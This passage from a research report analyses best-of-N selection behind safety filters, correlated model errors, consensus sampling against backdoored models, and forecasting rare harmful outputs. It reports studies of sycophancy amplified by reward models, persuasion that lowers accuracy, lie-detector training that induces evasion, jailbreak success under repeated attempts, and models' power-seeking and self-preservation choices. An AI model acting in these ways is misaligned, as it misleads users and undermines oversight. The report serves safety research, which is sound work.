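An unsafe choice can happen in two ways. Either no safe answer passed the filter, in which case no scorer could have helped, or both kinds passed and an unsafe answer had the highest score. The last two columns divide the unsafe choices at N = 256 accordingly:

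| Filter and scorer | Unsafe choices, N = 1 | Unsafe choices, N = 256 | No safe candidate | Unsafe outscored safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

(Percentages of the cases in which at least one answer passed. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

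With one sample, every unsafe choice is a case without a safe candidate. Drawing more samples almost eliminates such cases, since a safe answer usually turns up, but it also lets the scorer choose an unsafe answer over a safe one. This harm outweighed the benefit with Beaver but not with Skywork. The first two rows differ only in the scorer, so the ranking alone explains why the rate rose in one and fell in the other.

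The ShieldGemma test also shows how much a scorer can change the rate of unsafe outputs after filtering. When both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter, Beaver chose an unsafe one 35% of the time. It follows that about 40% of the prompts with any accepted answer had at least one unsafe accepted answer. A scorer that always ranked unsafe answers first would therefore have returned one for about 40% of prompts with any accepted answer, and a scorer that always ranked them last would have done so for only 1%. Beaver's rate was 14.8%.

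Beaver's training may explain its results. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the project behind it, had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and *Negating Negatives* (2024) uses Beaver to measure helpfulness and another model to measure harmlessness. When a request is harmful, the answers that look helpful are often the ones that comply. A developer might choose a helpfulness scorer because the filter is supposed to handle safety, but then the ranking doesn't penalize unsafe answers that the filter missed. One alternative, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tests, is to subtract a safety penalty from the score instead of relying on a pass-or-fail filter.

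### How much the experiment shows

The effect in real models was far smaller than in the simulation. With Beaver, unsafe choices were about 1.5 times as frequent as with a single accepted sample, compared with about 40 times in the simulation. With ShieldGemma, the increase was 2.7 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points on the two rates. This increase could be due to chance, although using the same prompts at both values of N makes the comparison more precise than these errors suggest.

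The percentages also leave out refusals. With ShieldGemma, the system returned nothing in 14.2% of cases at N = 1 and 1.3% at N = 256. Because more requests received an answer, the number of unsafe answers grew somewhat faster than the percentages in the table.

The labels are a larger source of doubt, because HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 78.3% of examples in *JailbreakBench*'s comparison and 88.3% in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). On the 596 texts used in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), it caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, but about one in six of the texts it flagged was harmless. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 16% of the harmless texts.

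That is more than the 9.1% of accepted answers that HarmBench's classifier flagged in the main experiment at N = 1. Its false alarm rate must have been lower there, perhaps because many of the answers were plain refusals, but false alarms could still make up a large part of the flagged answers. For every choice counted as unsafe in this experiment, Llama Guard was at least 95% confident that the answer was safe and HarmBench's classifier disagreed, and Llama Guard was probably right in some of these cases.

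False alarms could contribute to the rise. If a harmless answer looks like compliance, the classifier may flag it and Beaver may score it highly for the same reason. Wachi and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini grade the chosen answers, scoring unsafe or useless ones zero. With Beaver, these grades fell as N grew, which suggests the answers did get worse. But GPT-5 mini is another model, and its grades mix safety with usefulness. Human labels for a few hundred of the chosen answers would resolve much of this uncertainty.

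The experiment also used requests meant to produce harmful answers. Unsafe answers averaged 9.1%, which isn't rare, and some prompts may have produced them most of the time. Ordinary requests should lead to far fewer. The ranking might also favor unsafe answers less, because a helpful answer to an ordinary question is seldom harmful. The experiment therefore can't show how often a filtered system would return harmful text in everyday use, or what happens to an output with a base rate of one in a million. Its clearest result is that two scorers behind the same filter moved the rate of unsafe answers in opposite directions, so the filter's error rate alone doesn't determine the risk of the whole system.

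### Limiting the advantage of a high score

Wachi and colleagues propose a rule that weakens the ranking. It first cuts off extreme scores at a fixed minimum and maximum. It then draws one accepted sample at random, with each sample's chance proportional to

max(0, (score − λ)/β).

The constant β sets how strongly the rule favors high scores, and the system adjusts λ so that these weights average 1. Samples that score below λ are never chosen, and above λ a higher score gives a better chance. If R is the difference between the maximum and minimum scores, no sample is more than 1 + R/β times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a purely random choice, however large N is.

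In the simulation, R was 4 and β was 1, so the rule could choose unsafe outputs at most 12.5% of the time, five times the 2.5% expected from random choice. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With smaller β, the rule behaves more like best-of-N. At N = 8,192, unsafe choices rose to 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02.

The paper also proves a general limit for any selection rule that stays close to a random choice among accepted samples. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted samples, and let C be the average of the squared weights, which is 1 for a purely random choice. The probability of an unsafe choice then differs from κ by at most

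√((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)).

This limit doesn't depend on N, but it can be loose. With κ = 2.5% and C = 5, the limit is 34% unsafe choices, far above both the 12.5% figure and the observed rates.

The gentler rule doesn't identify which accepted samples are unsafe, so it can't correct the filter's mistakes. It also reduces the benefit of a scorer that ranks safe answers higher. In the language-model experiment with the Skywork scorer, the rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. With Beaver, it kept the rate closer to that of a random choice. A developer who doesn't know how the scorer ranks unsafe answers that pass the filter can use the gentler rule for protection in case the scorer ranks them high, but gives up some safety if the scorer ranks them low.

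### A related result in robots

The closest independent test comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The system draws up to 75 candidate movements. A physics simulator predicts how far each would advance the task and whether it would break a safety rule, for example by touching a person's hand. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions.

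In one analysis, saved decisions were replayed with the filter-and-rank rule, using predictions in which the positions of objects were off by about 10 centimeters. The rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. Decisions that were counted only with 75 candidates could account for some or all of the 66 additional unsafe choices. With five candidates, the count left out 268 decisions because the simulator predicted no safe movement for them. With 75, every decision had at least one movement predicted to be safe.

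Two other kinds of error provide firmer evidence. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, the number of chosen movements that were predicted to be safe but were actually unsafe rose from 17 to 50 as N grew. When it responded too strongly, the number rose from 16 to 42. The total number of decisions varied by less than 1%. These runs ranked movements by the sum of safety and progress, but Khattar and colleagues point out that the filter-and-rank rule would have made the same choice in each of these cases.

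Selection still made the robot slightly safer overall. Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With error-free predictions, it fell to 4.5%. The faulty simulator still blocked many unsafe movements, but its errors removed most of the benefit a correct one would have brought. The study supports the mechanism Wachi and colleagues describe, but it used artificial errors and did not test language output.

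### Sycophancy

A harmful output can also be one that no safety filter checks for. The best-studied example is sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Several studies directly test how best-of-N affects it, but none shows that sycophantic answers were rare before selection.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the reward model used to train Claude 2 to choose among up to 32 answers by an earlier Claude model. Selection made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But Papadatos and Freedman (2024) note in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that sycophantic feedback, such as praising a text because the user likes it, became more common. They found the same increase with a different model and scorer on 300 poems. When they subtracted a penalty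 for signs of sycophancy in the scorer's internal activity, selection reduced sycophantic feedback instead.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a case where the truthful answer could be the rare one. They told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers to each. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect scorer would have returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because a truthful answer was available in the other 75% of cases. The Claude 2 reward model returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, which means it chose one in about two thirds of the cases where a truthful answer was available.

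Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why results differ between prompts. Let g be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other, and let u be the answer's score quantile. They show that best-of-N changes the frequency of sycophancy by exactly

N × Cov(g, u^(N−1)),

where Cov is the covariance over single samples from the model. This is the selection integral from the start of the report in another form. The change is positive if sycophantic answers are more common than average among the highest scores.

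Shapira and colleagues had models write 64 answers that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers ran best-of-N on answers from a separate model, sycophancy increased with N on those prompts and decreased on the rest. The models wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, so the scores may partly reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone. Even so, the scores predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall for answers written without those instructions.

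The scorers probably learned to favor sycophantic answers from people's choices, although people don't always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the preference for validation is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. An average over many prompts can therefore hide the prompts where selection makes sycophancy worse.

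### Deception

There appears to be no published test of how best-of-N affects rare deception. The closest evidence from human subjects concerns accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with tens of thousands of British adults. In one experiment, a scorer trained to predict persuasion chose each reply from 12 candidates. With two Llama models, this increased the shift in opinions by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

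Inaccurate claims weren't rare in these conversations, and an inaccurate claim isn't necessarily a lie. The inaccuracy may have been a side effect of the chosen replies containing more factual claims. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. The number of candidates was fixed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether accuracy would keep falling as N grows.

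*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that models trained with the help of a lie detector lied much more often when the detector caught fewer lies. A weak detector might cause a similar problem in selection, but training changes the model, while best-of-N only chooses among answers the model already gives. Testing this directly would require a model that lies in perhaps one answer in a thousand and a judge with a false alarm rate well below that.

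## Do samples and models make the same mistakes?

A second voter, checker or safety filter catches a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Repeated samples from one model all share that model's systematic errors. Different models may have different errors, but developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so their mistakes can coincide too.

### When a shared cause misleads every voter

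Samples from one model are independent on any single question, but not when pooled over many questions. If the first sample is wrong, the question is more likely to be one the model tends to get wrong, so the second sample is also more likely to be wrong.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, describes this with a hidden factor S that affects all voters at once. For repeated samples from one model, S is the question itself. For different models, it could be a false claim that many websites repeat. Given S, each voter is right with probability p(S), independently of the others. By the jury theorem, a very large vote between two answers is then right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. Leaving aside the case where p(S) is exactly one half, its error rate over all questions is therefore

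probability that p(S) < ½.

Adding voters can't remove this error. Suppose voters are right 82% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 18% of the time on the tenth, which misleads them. A large vote gets every misleading question wrong, so its error rate settles at 10%. The voters' average accuracy is 75.6%, so a large vote would almost always be right if their errors were independent.

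### How many independent voters a group is worth

Let γ be the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. If a single vote has variance v, the average of N votes has variance v(1 + (N − 1)γ)/N. The average of N independent votes has variance v/N. In this sense, N correlated voters are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ = 0.2, which is also the correlation in the example above, this gives:

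| Voters | Equivalent independent voters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 |

The limit is 1/γ, or five voters.

The effective number of voters measures how much the vote share varies, which isn't enough to determine the error rate. Suppose voters are right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 55% of the time on the rest. The correlation is again about 0.2, but voters are right more than half the time on every question, so a large enough vote is almost always right. Correlation only increases the number of votes needed here, whereas the misleading questions in the first example limit accuracy no matter how many votes are added.

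### How often different models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
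|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, they are more likely to make the same mistake.

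Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in the MMLU-Pro knowledge test that all 37 models in the study got wrong, and traced some cases of near-unanimous agreement to flaws in the test.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such correlation affects a vote. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, whereas fewer than one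 would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

A vote can't return an answer that no voter gives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition problems from MATH-500. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Neither voting among these models nor any rule for choosing which one to trust could therefore score above 94.8% on the 330 problems. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

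Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three voters are each wrong half of the time, and any two voters' errors are independent. If on each question either exactly one voter or all three are wrong, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three are wrong 25% of the time. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally likely combinations, all three are never wrong together, even though the pairwise correlations are the same. For the 67 models, a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all would fail on 2.3% of problems, less than half the actual rate.

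### Does mixing models help?

Some mistakes are specific to one model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. These errors were about as common in larger models as in smaller ones, while errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models. A larger N can't expose the consistent errors, because every sample gives the same answer. But when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This figure probably understates the overlap, because an error counted as shared only if the second model also made it consistently.

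Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used such differences to choose among twelve answers by Qwen3-235B. Qwen and three models from other companies each solved the problem once, and the system returned the answer that most of the four gave. This method scored 56.7% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, while a vote among the twelve samples scored 36.7%. It returned the correct answer whenever one of the twelve samples contained it. Part of such a gain could come from using stronger models, as with the helper models that override a vote, but Liu reports that the advantage remained in comparisons matched for accuracy.

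The method helped less on science questions. On GPQA, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, although at least one of the twelve samples was correct for 53.0% of the questions. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, but never on the AIME. The 14.3% figure may be too high. The panel, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, while Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample from the same test. Differences in prompts or grading could have caused some of the apparent shared errors.

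Correlation matters even more for checkers that have to find a rare correct answer. If two checkers accept shares f₁ and f₂ of wrong answers, and γ is the correlation between these errors, then according to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, both accept the same wrong answer with probability

f₁f₂ + γ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

In the earlier example of two checkers that each accept 1% of wrong answers, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share that both accept from 0.01% to 0.31%. The share of accepted samples that are correct then falls from 91% to 25%.

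Choosing checkers from different model families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Under the formula, each checker's accuracy matters more. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each accepts only 15%, joint acceptance falls to 6.8% even with the correlation still at 0.36.

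### Consensus sampling

A vote needs answers that match, which long texts almost never do. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid this by comparing how probable each model finds the same text. Their algorithm uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It works in rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
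2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that exact answer.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these values divided by the mean of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start another round. After R rejections, abstain, which means returning no answer.

If only one model is likely to write an answer, the answer's mean probability is high across all the models but low across the s models least likely to write it, so the algorithm usually rejects it. This works without any check of whether the text is harmful, which matters when inspection can't find the harm, as with a well-hidden security flaw in a long program.

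For any set of harmful outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its probability of producing a harmful output. The proof starts with a single round, in which the algorithm draws a given answer with a probability equal to the mean of the probabilities that the k models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that mean, so the round returns the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of those k probabilities. That is at most the mean over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful answers shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, and R rounds multiply it by at most R.

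Suppose models A and B produce a harmful output once in a million samples, while model C produces it once in a hundred. Otherwise, all three give the same ordinary answer. With k = 3 and s = 2, the values are:

| | Ordinary answer | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under A and under B | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| Probability under C | 99% | 1% |
| Mean of all three | 99.67% | 0.33% |
| Mean of the two smallest | 99.50% | 0.0001% |
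| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 99.8% | 0.03% |

Choosing a model at random would return the harmful output once in 300 requests. Consensus sampling returns it about once in a million, and its guaranteed upper limit with five rounds (R = 5) is five in a million. The algorithm abstains 0.5% of the time with one round and almost never with five.

The protection depends on B not sharing C's flaw. If B also produced the harmful output 1% of the time, the mean of the two smallest values would be 0.5%, and the system would return it about once in 200 requests.

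### What agreement costs

The three models in the example almost always write the same text. Real models word their answers differently, and consensus sampling compares exact texts. Suppose A and B each choose among 100 equally likely wordings of the same explanation. They share ten wordings, and C uses none of A's or B's. Each shared wording has a probability of 1% under A, 1% under B and 0% under C, so the mean of the two smallest values is 0.5%. Across all ten, a round has a 5% chance of returning an answer. With R = 10, the system abstains on 60% of requests.

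In general, if Z is the probability that one round returns an answer, the system abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R.

Raising R to 100 lowers abstention to 0.6% in this example but allows more risk. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, whatever R is, the total risk never exceeds 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, or 20 times that average in this example. The same limit applies if a user keeps resubmitting a request until the system answers.

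Overlap between models can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even harmless models trained in the same way had very little overlap. They expect more overlap for short, constrained answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no.

The paper's own image test avoided this problem. Two of its three sources were the same image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four. The test confirms that the algorithm works as the mathematics predicts, but because the two ordinary sources overlapped completely, it doesn't show how often the algorithm would abstain with independently developed models.

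Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on text in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained two models to end every answer with a joke and to begin it with a label that was different for each model. Consensus sampling on complete answers abstained on all 64 requests, because neither model was likely to write the other's label. Comparing the models token by token worked better. This version gives each possible next token the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales. It kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and removed both labels. The proof above doesn't cover this version, because rescaling at every token can raise the probability of a complete answer.

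Requiring agreement also removes good answers that only one model finds. If the "harmful output" in the table above were instead the only correct proof, consensus sampling would suppress it just as strongly, because A and B almost never write it. A proof checker would accept it. Kalai and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable because, without a way to check the answer, a uniquely capable model looks the same as a malicious one.

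Requiring fewer models to agree recovers some of these answers. When Narang and colleagues trained only three of four models to add the joke, requiring all four to support each token removed the joke from all 128 answers, while requiring only three kept it in 104. But in a separate test with four models, the same three-model rule let through more bad medical advice as more of the models learned to give it. Out of 80 answers, 1 was bad when one model had learned to give bad advice, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had.

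Jailbreaks cause a similar problem, because some work on many models. On such a prompt, even the s safest models may have a high risk, so a limit of R times their risk gives no protection. Consensus sampling is better suited to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. To defeat it, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models.

### When to return nothing

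A system that can abstain may return a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. If returning no answer does harm of size a and returning a wrong answer does a larger harm w, the system should answer only when the probability of being correct is above 1 − a/w. Aksu calls this Chow's rule. If a wrong answer is twenty times as harmful as no answer, the threshold is 95%.

Shared errors make it easy to overestimate that probability. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent. A system with a 95% threshold should therefore have abstained. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, the level of final agreement barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones on the MedQA test, with an AUC of 0.512, where guessing gives 0.5. A score based on how the models reached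 agreement did better, at 0.696. Evidence against the agreed answer changed it in 14% to 26.5% of cases when it was wrong, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% when it was right.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) takes the opposite approach and removes abstention from consensus sampling. Its method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R rounds. If all of them fail, it takes up to s rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. Among these, it returns the one with the largest total probability under the k − s models that rate it most probable. The limit on risk becomes

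R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns a harmful answer. The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R. That requires R to be large compared with 1/Z. If Z is 0.1% and R is 100, the last step handles 90% of requests, and the guarantee provides almost no protection.

The paper tested both methods on simulated groups of safe and unsafe models. It reports how often a safe model wrote the returned answer and how often the system abstained. Unsafe models must have written the rest:

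| | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 12.6% | 11.7% | 75.8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0% |

The new method gave about six times as many answers from safe models, but also almost twice as many from unsafe ones. If answers from safe models do no harm, the two methods do equal harm when an answer from an unsafe model is about seven times as bad as no answer. Above that ratio, the other method does less harm because it abstains more often.

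## Can small tests predict rare outputs at large scale?

Best-of-N can make a rare harmful output up to N times as frequent, so before releasing a system, a developer needs to know how often such outputs occur. Safety tests often use a few hundred or a few thousand prompts with one answer each, and may find no harmful outputs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates that are too low for these tests to measure directly.

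### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer draws m independent samples and none is harmful. If the base rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^m, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/m. At any higher base rate, m samples would include a harmful output more than 95% of the time, so 3/m is the upper limit on the base rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Samples, none harmful | Base rate could be as high as | Harmful outputs per million requests at that rate |
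|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1 |

A test that finds no harmful outputs provides little assurance if the system will later produce many more outputs than were tested. If harmful outputs occur at a base rate of 4.6 in 100,000, there is a 95% chance that a test of 1,000 samples finds none and that the next 100,000 samples include at least one.

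### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

A prompt can sometimes produce harmful output without doing so in a test. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 500 attempts, a single answer will almost certainly be a refusal, but that rate is still a warning. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this rate for every prompt in a small test. They then used the highest rates to forecast the highest rates in a much larger set of prompts.

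They first convert each base rate p to the score −log(−log p), which rises without limit as p approaches 100%. A forecast on this scale therefore never implies a probability above 100%. They assume that, for the most dangerous prompts,

log(share of prompts with a score above s) = a·s + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples, shows that many distributions have upper tails of this shape, but not all.

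For example, suppose the line puts one prompt in 100 at a base rate of 0.1% or more, and one in 1,000 at 1% or more. As powers of ten, these rates are 10^(−3) and 10^(−2), so the exponent shrank by a factor of 1.5. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor at every further tenfold step:

| Share of prompts | Base rate at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
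| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 26% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and found that none produced harm much more than 1% of the time would forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts produces harm about 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 model-written prompts for each. In the main experiments, they calculated, without sampling, the probability that a Claude model would write one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the test sizes.

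The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than three on average. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated in 34% of cases and the normal distribution in 72%.

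One fixed sentence is a crude measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. When a prompt in the larger set had a rate above 50% but none in the test did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

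### Forecasting power-seeking choices

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a role, such as a legal or medical assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one misaligned. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the power-seeking option is to design new policies for the agency instead of analyzing its existing ones.

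On single questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, while forecasts from the normal distribution were off by 12. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has a probability above 50%. In those cases, the errors were 14 points and, for the normal distribution, 18. Forecasts of how many system prompts would exceed 50% were off by a factor of about 11, while those from the normal distribution were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

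These figures combine all three behaviors, so they don't measure how well the method forecasts power-seeking alone. When the researchers averaged the probabilities over ten questions, the normal distribution did about as well as the line. They also caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### When the test lacks the worst kind of prompt

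The line describes only the kinds of prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has an unusual format that makes the model comply half the time. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, in which case the forecast reflects only the other prompts. A test with 100,000 prompts would include about ten.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

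They also show that random variation in a small test tends to raise the forecast, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Leaving out a kind of prompt lowers the forecast, and a curved tail can raise or lower it. A method whose forecasts are too high for one set of prompts can therefore produce forecasts that are too low for another, which is the more dangerous error.

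Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line, and discouraging changes that make it riskier. On the toxic prompts, this training cut the squared forecast error by a median factor of 3.3. The method requires changing the model, so it can't help an outside evaluator who has to judge the model as it is.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

A different kind of forecast estimates what happens when users repeat the same prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called SABER. "Best-of-N" in the title means that an attack succeeds if any of N attempts does, so SABER forecasts the any-of-N harm rate.

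SABER assumes that base rates vary across prompts according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero this has the shape that produces a power law, as with repeated sampling on mathematics problems, so the share of prompts without a harmful output falls as N^(−α). The researchers estimate α from how the number of harmful outputs varies between prompts. If a test with m attempts per prompt gives a harm rate of H(m), the forecast for a larger N is

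H(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − H(m)) × (m/N)^α.

Suppose 80% of prompts produce a harmful output within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. With ten times as many attempts, the share of prompts that have produced no harmful output should fall from 20% to 20% × 0.1^0.4, or about 8%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 92%.

The simplest alternative is to put each prompt's observed rate into the exposure formula. But if a prompt produces no harmful output in 100 attempts, its observed rate is zero, and the formula predicts no harmful output for any N. By the rule of three, the prompt's base rate could be as high as 3%, which would make a harmful output practically certain within 1,000 attempts.

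Feng and colleagues compared SABER with the simple method on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then forecast the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts. SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In one combination, where the true rate was 92.6%, SABER forecast 89.4% and the simple method 77.2%.

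This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, but it may not hold for larger ones. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations, and SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates. The forecast will be too high at large N, however, if the model never complies with some of the requests. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that attack success follows no clean power law because the exponent changes as N grows.

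### How safety rankings reverse

The average base rate and α together determine which of two models is safer at a given N. Suppose model A has an average base rate of 1% and an α of 1, and model B has an average of 2% and an α of 0.1. Most of B's harmful outputs come from a few prompts, and it almost never produces harm on the rest. A's are spread more evenly. Under the Beta assumption, their any-of-N harm rates are:

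| N | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 100 | 50% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 42% |

A looks twice as safe as B with one attempt, but fails on more than twice as many prompts with 1,000. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B similarly swapped ranks in the 10,000-sample experiment. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that succeeded less often on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

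### Sampling from a less safe version

These forecasts need a base rate for each prompt, and measuring a low rate by counting takes many samples. If harm occurs once in 10,000 samples, drawing 10,000 samples yields only one harmful output on average. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct for its higher rate of harm. An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), also used importance sampling, but changed how often each prompt was drawn rather than how the model answered.

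Let P(y) be the probability of an answer y under the real model and Q(y) its probability under the less safe version. Let h(y) be 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With m answers drawn from the less safe version, the estimated base rate is

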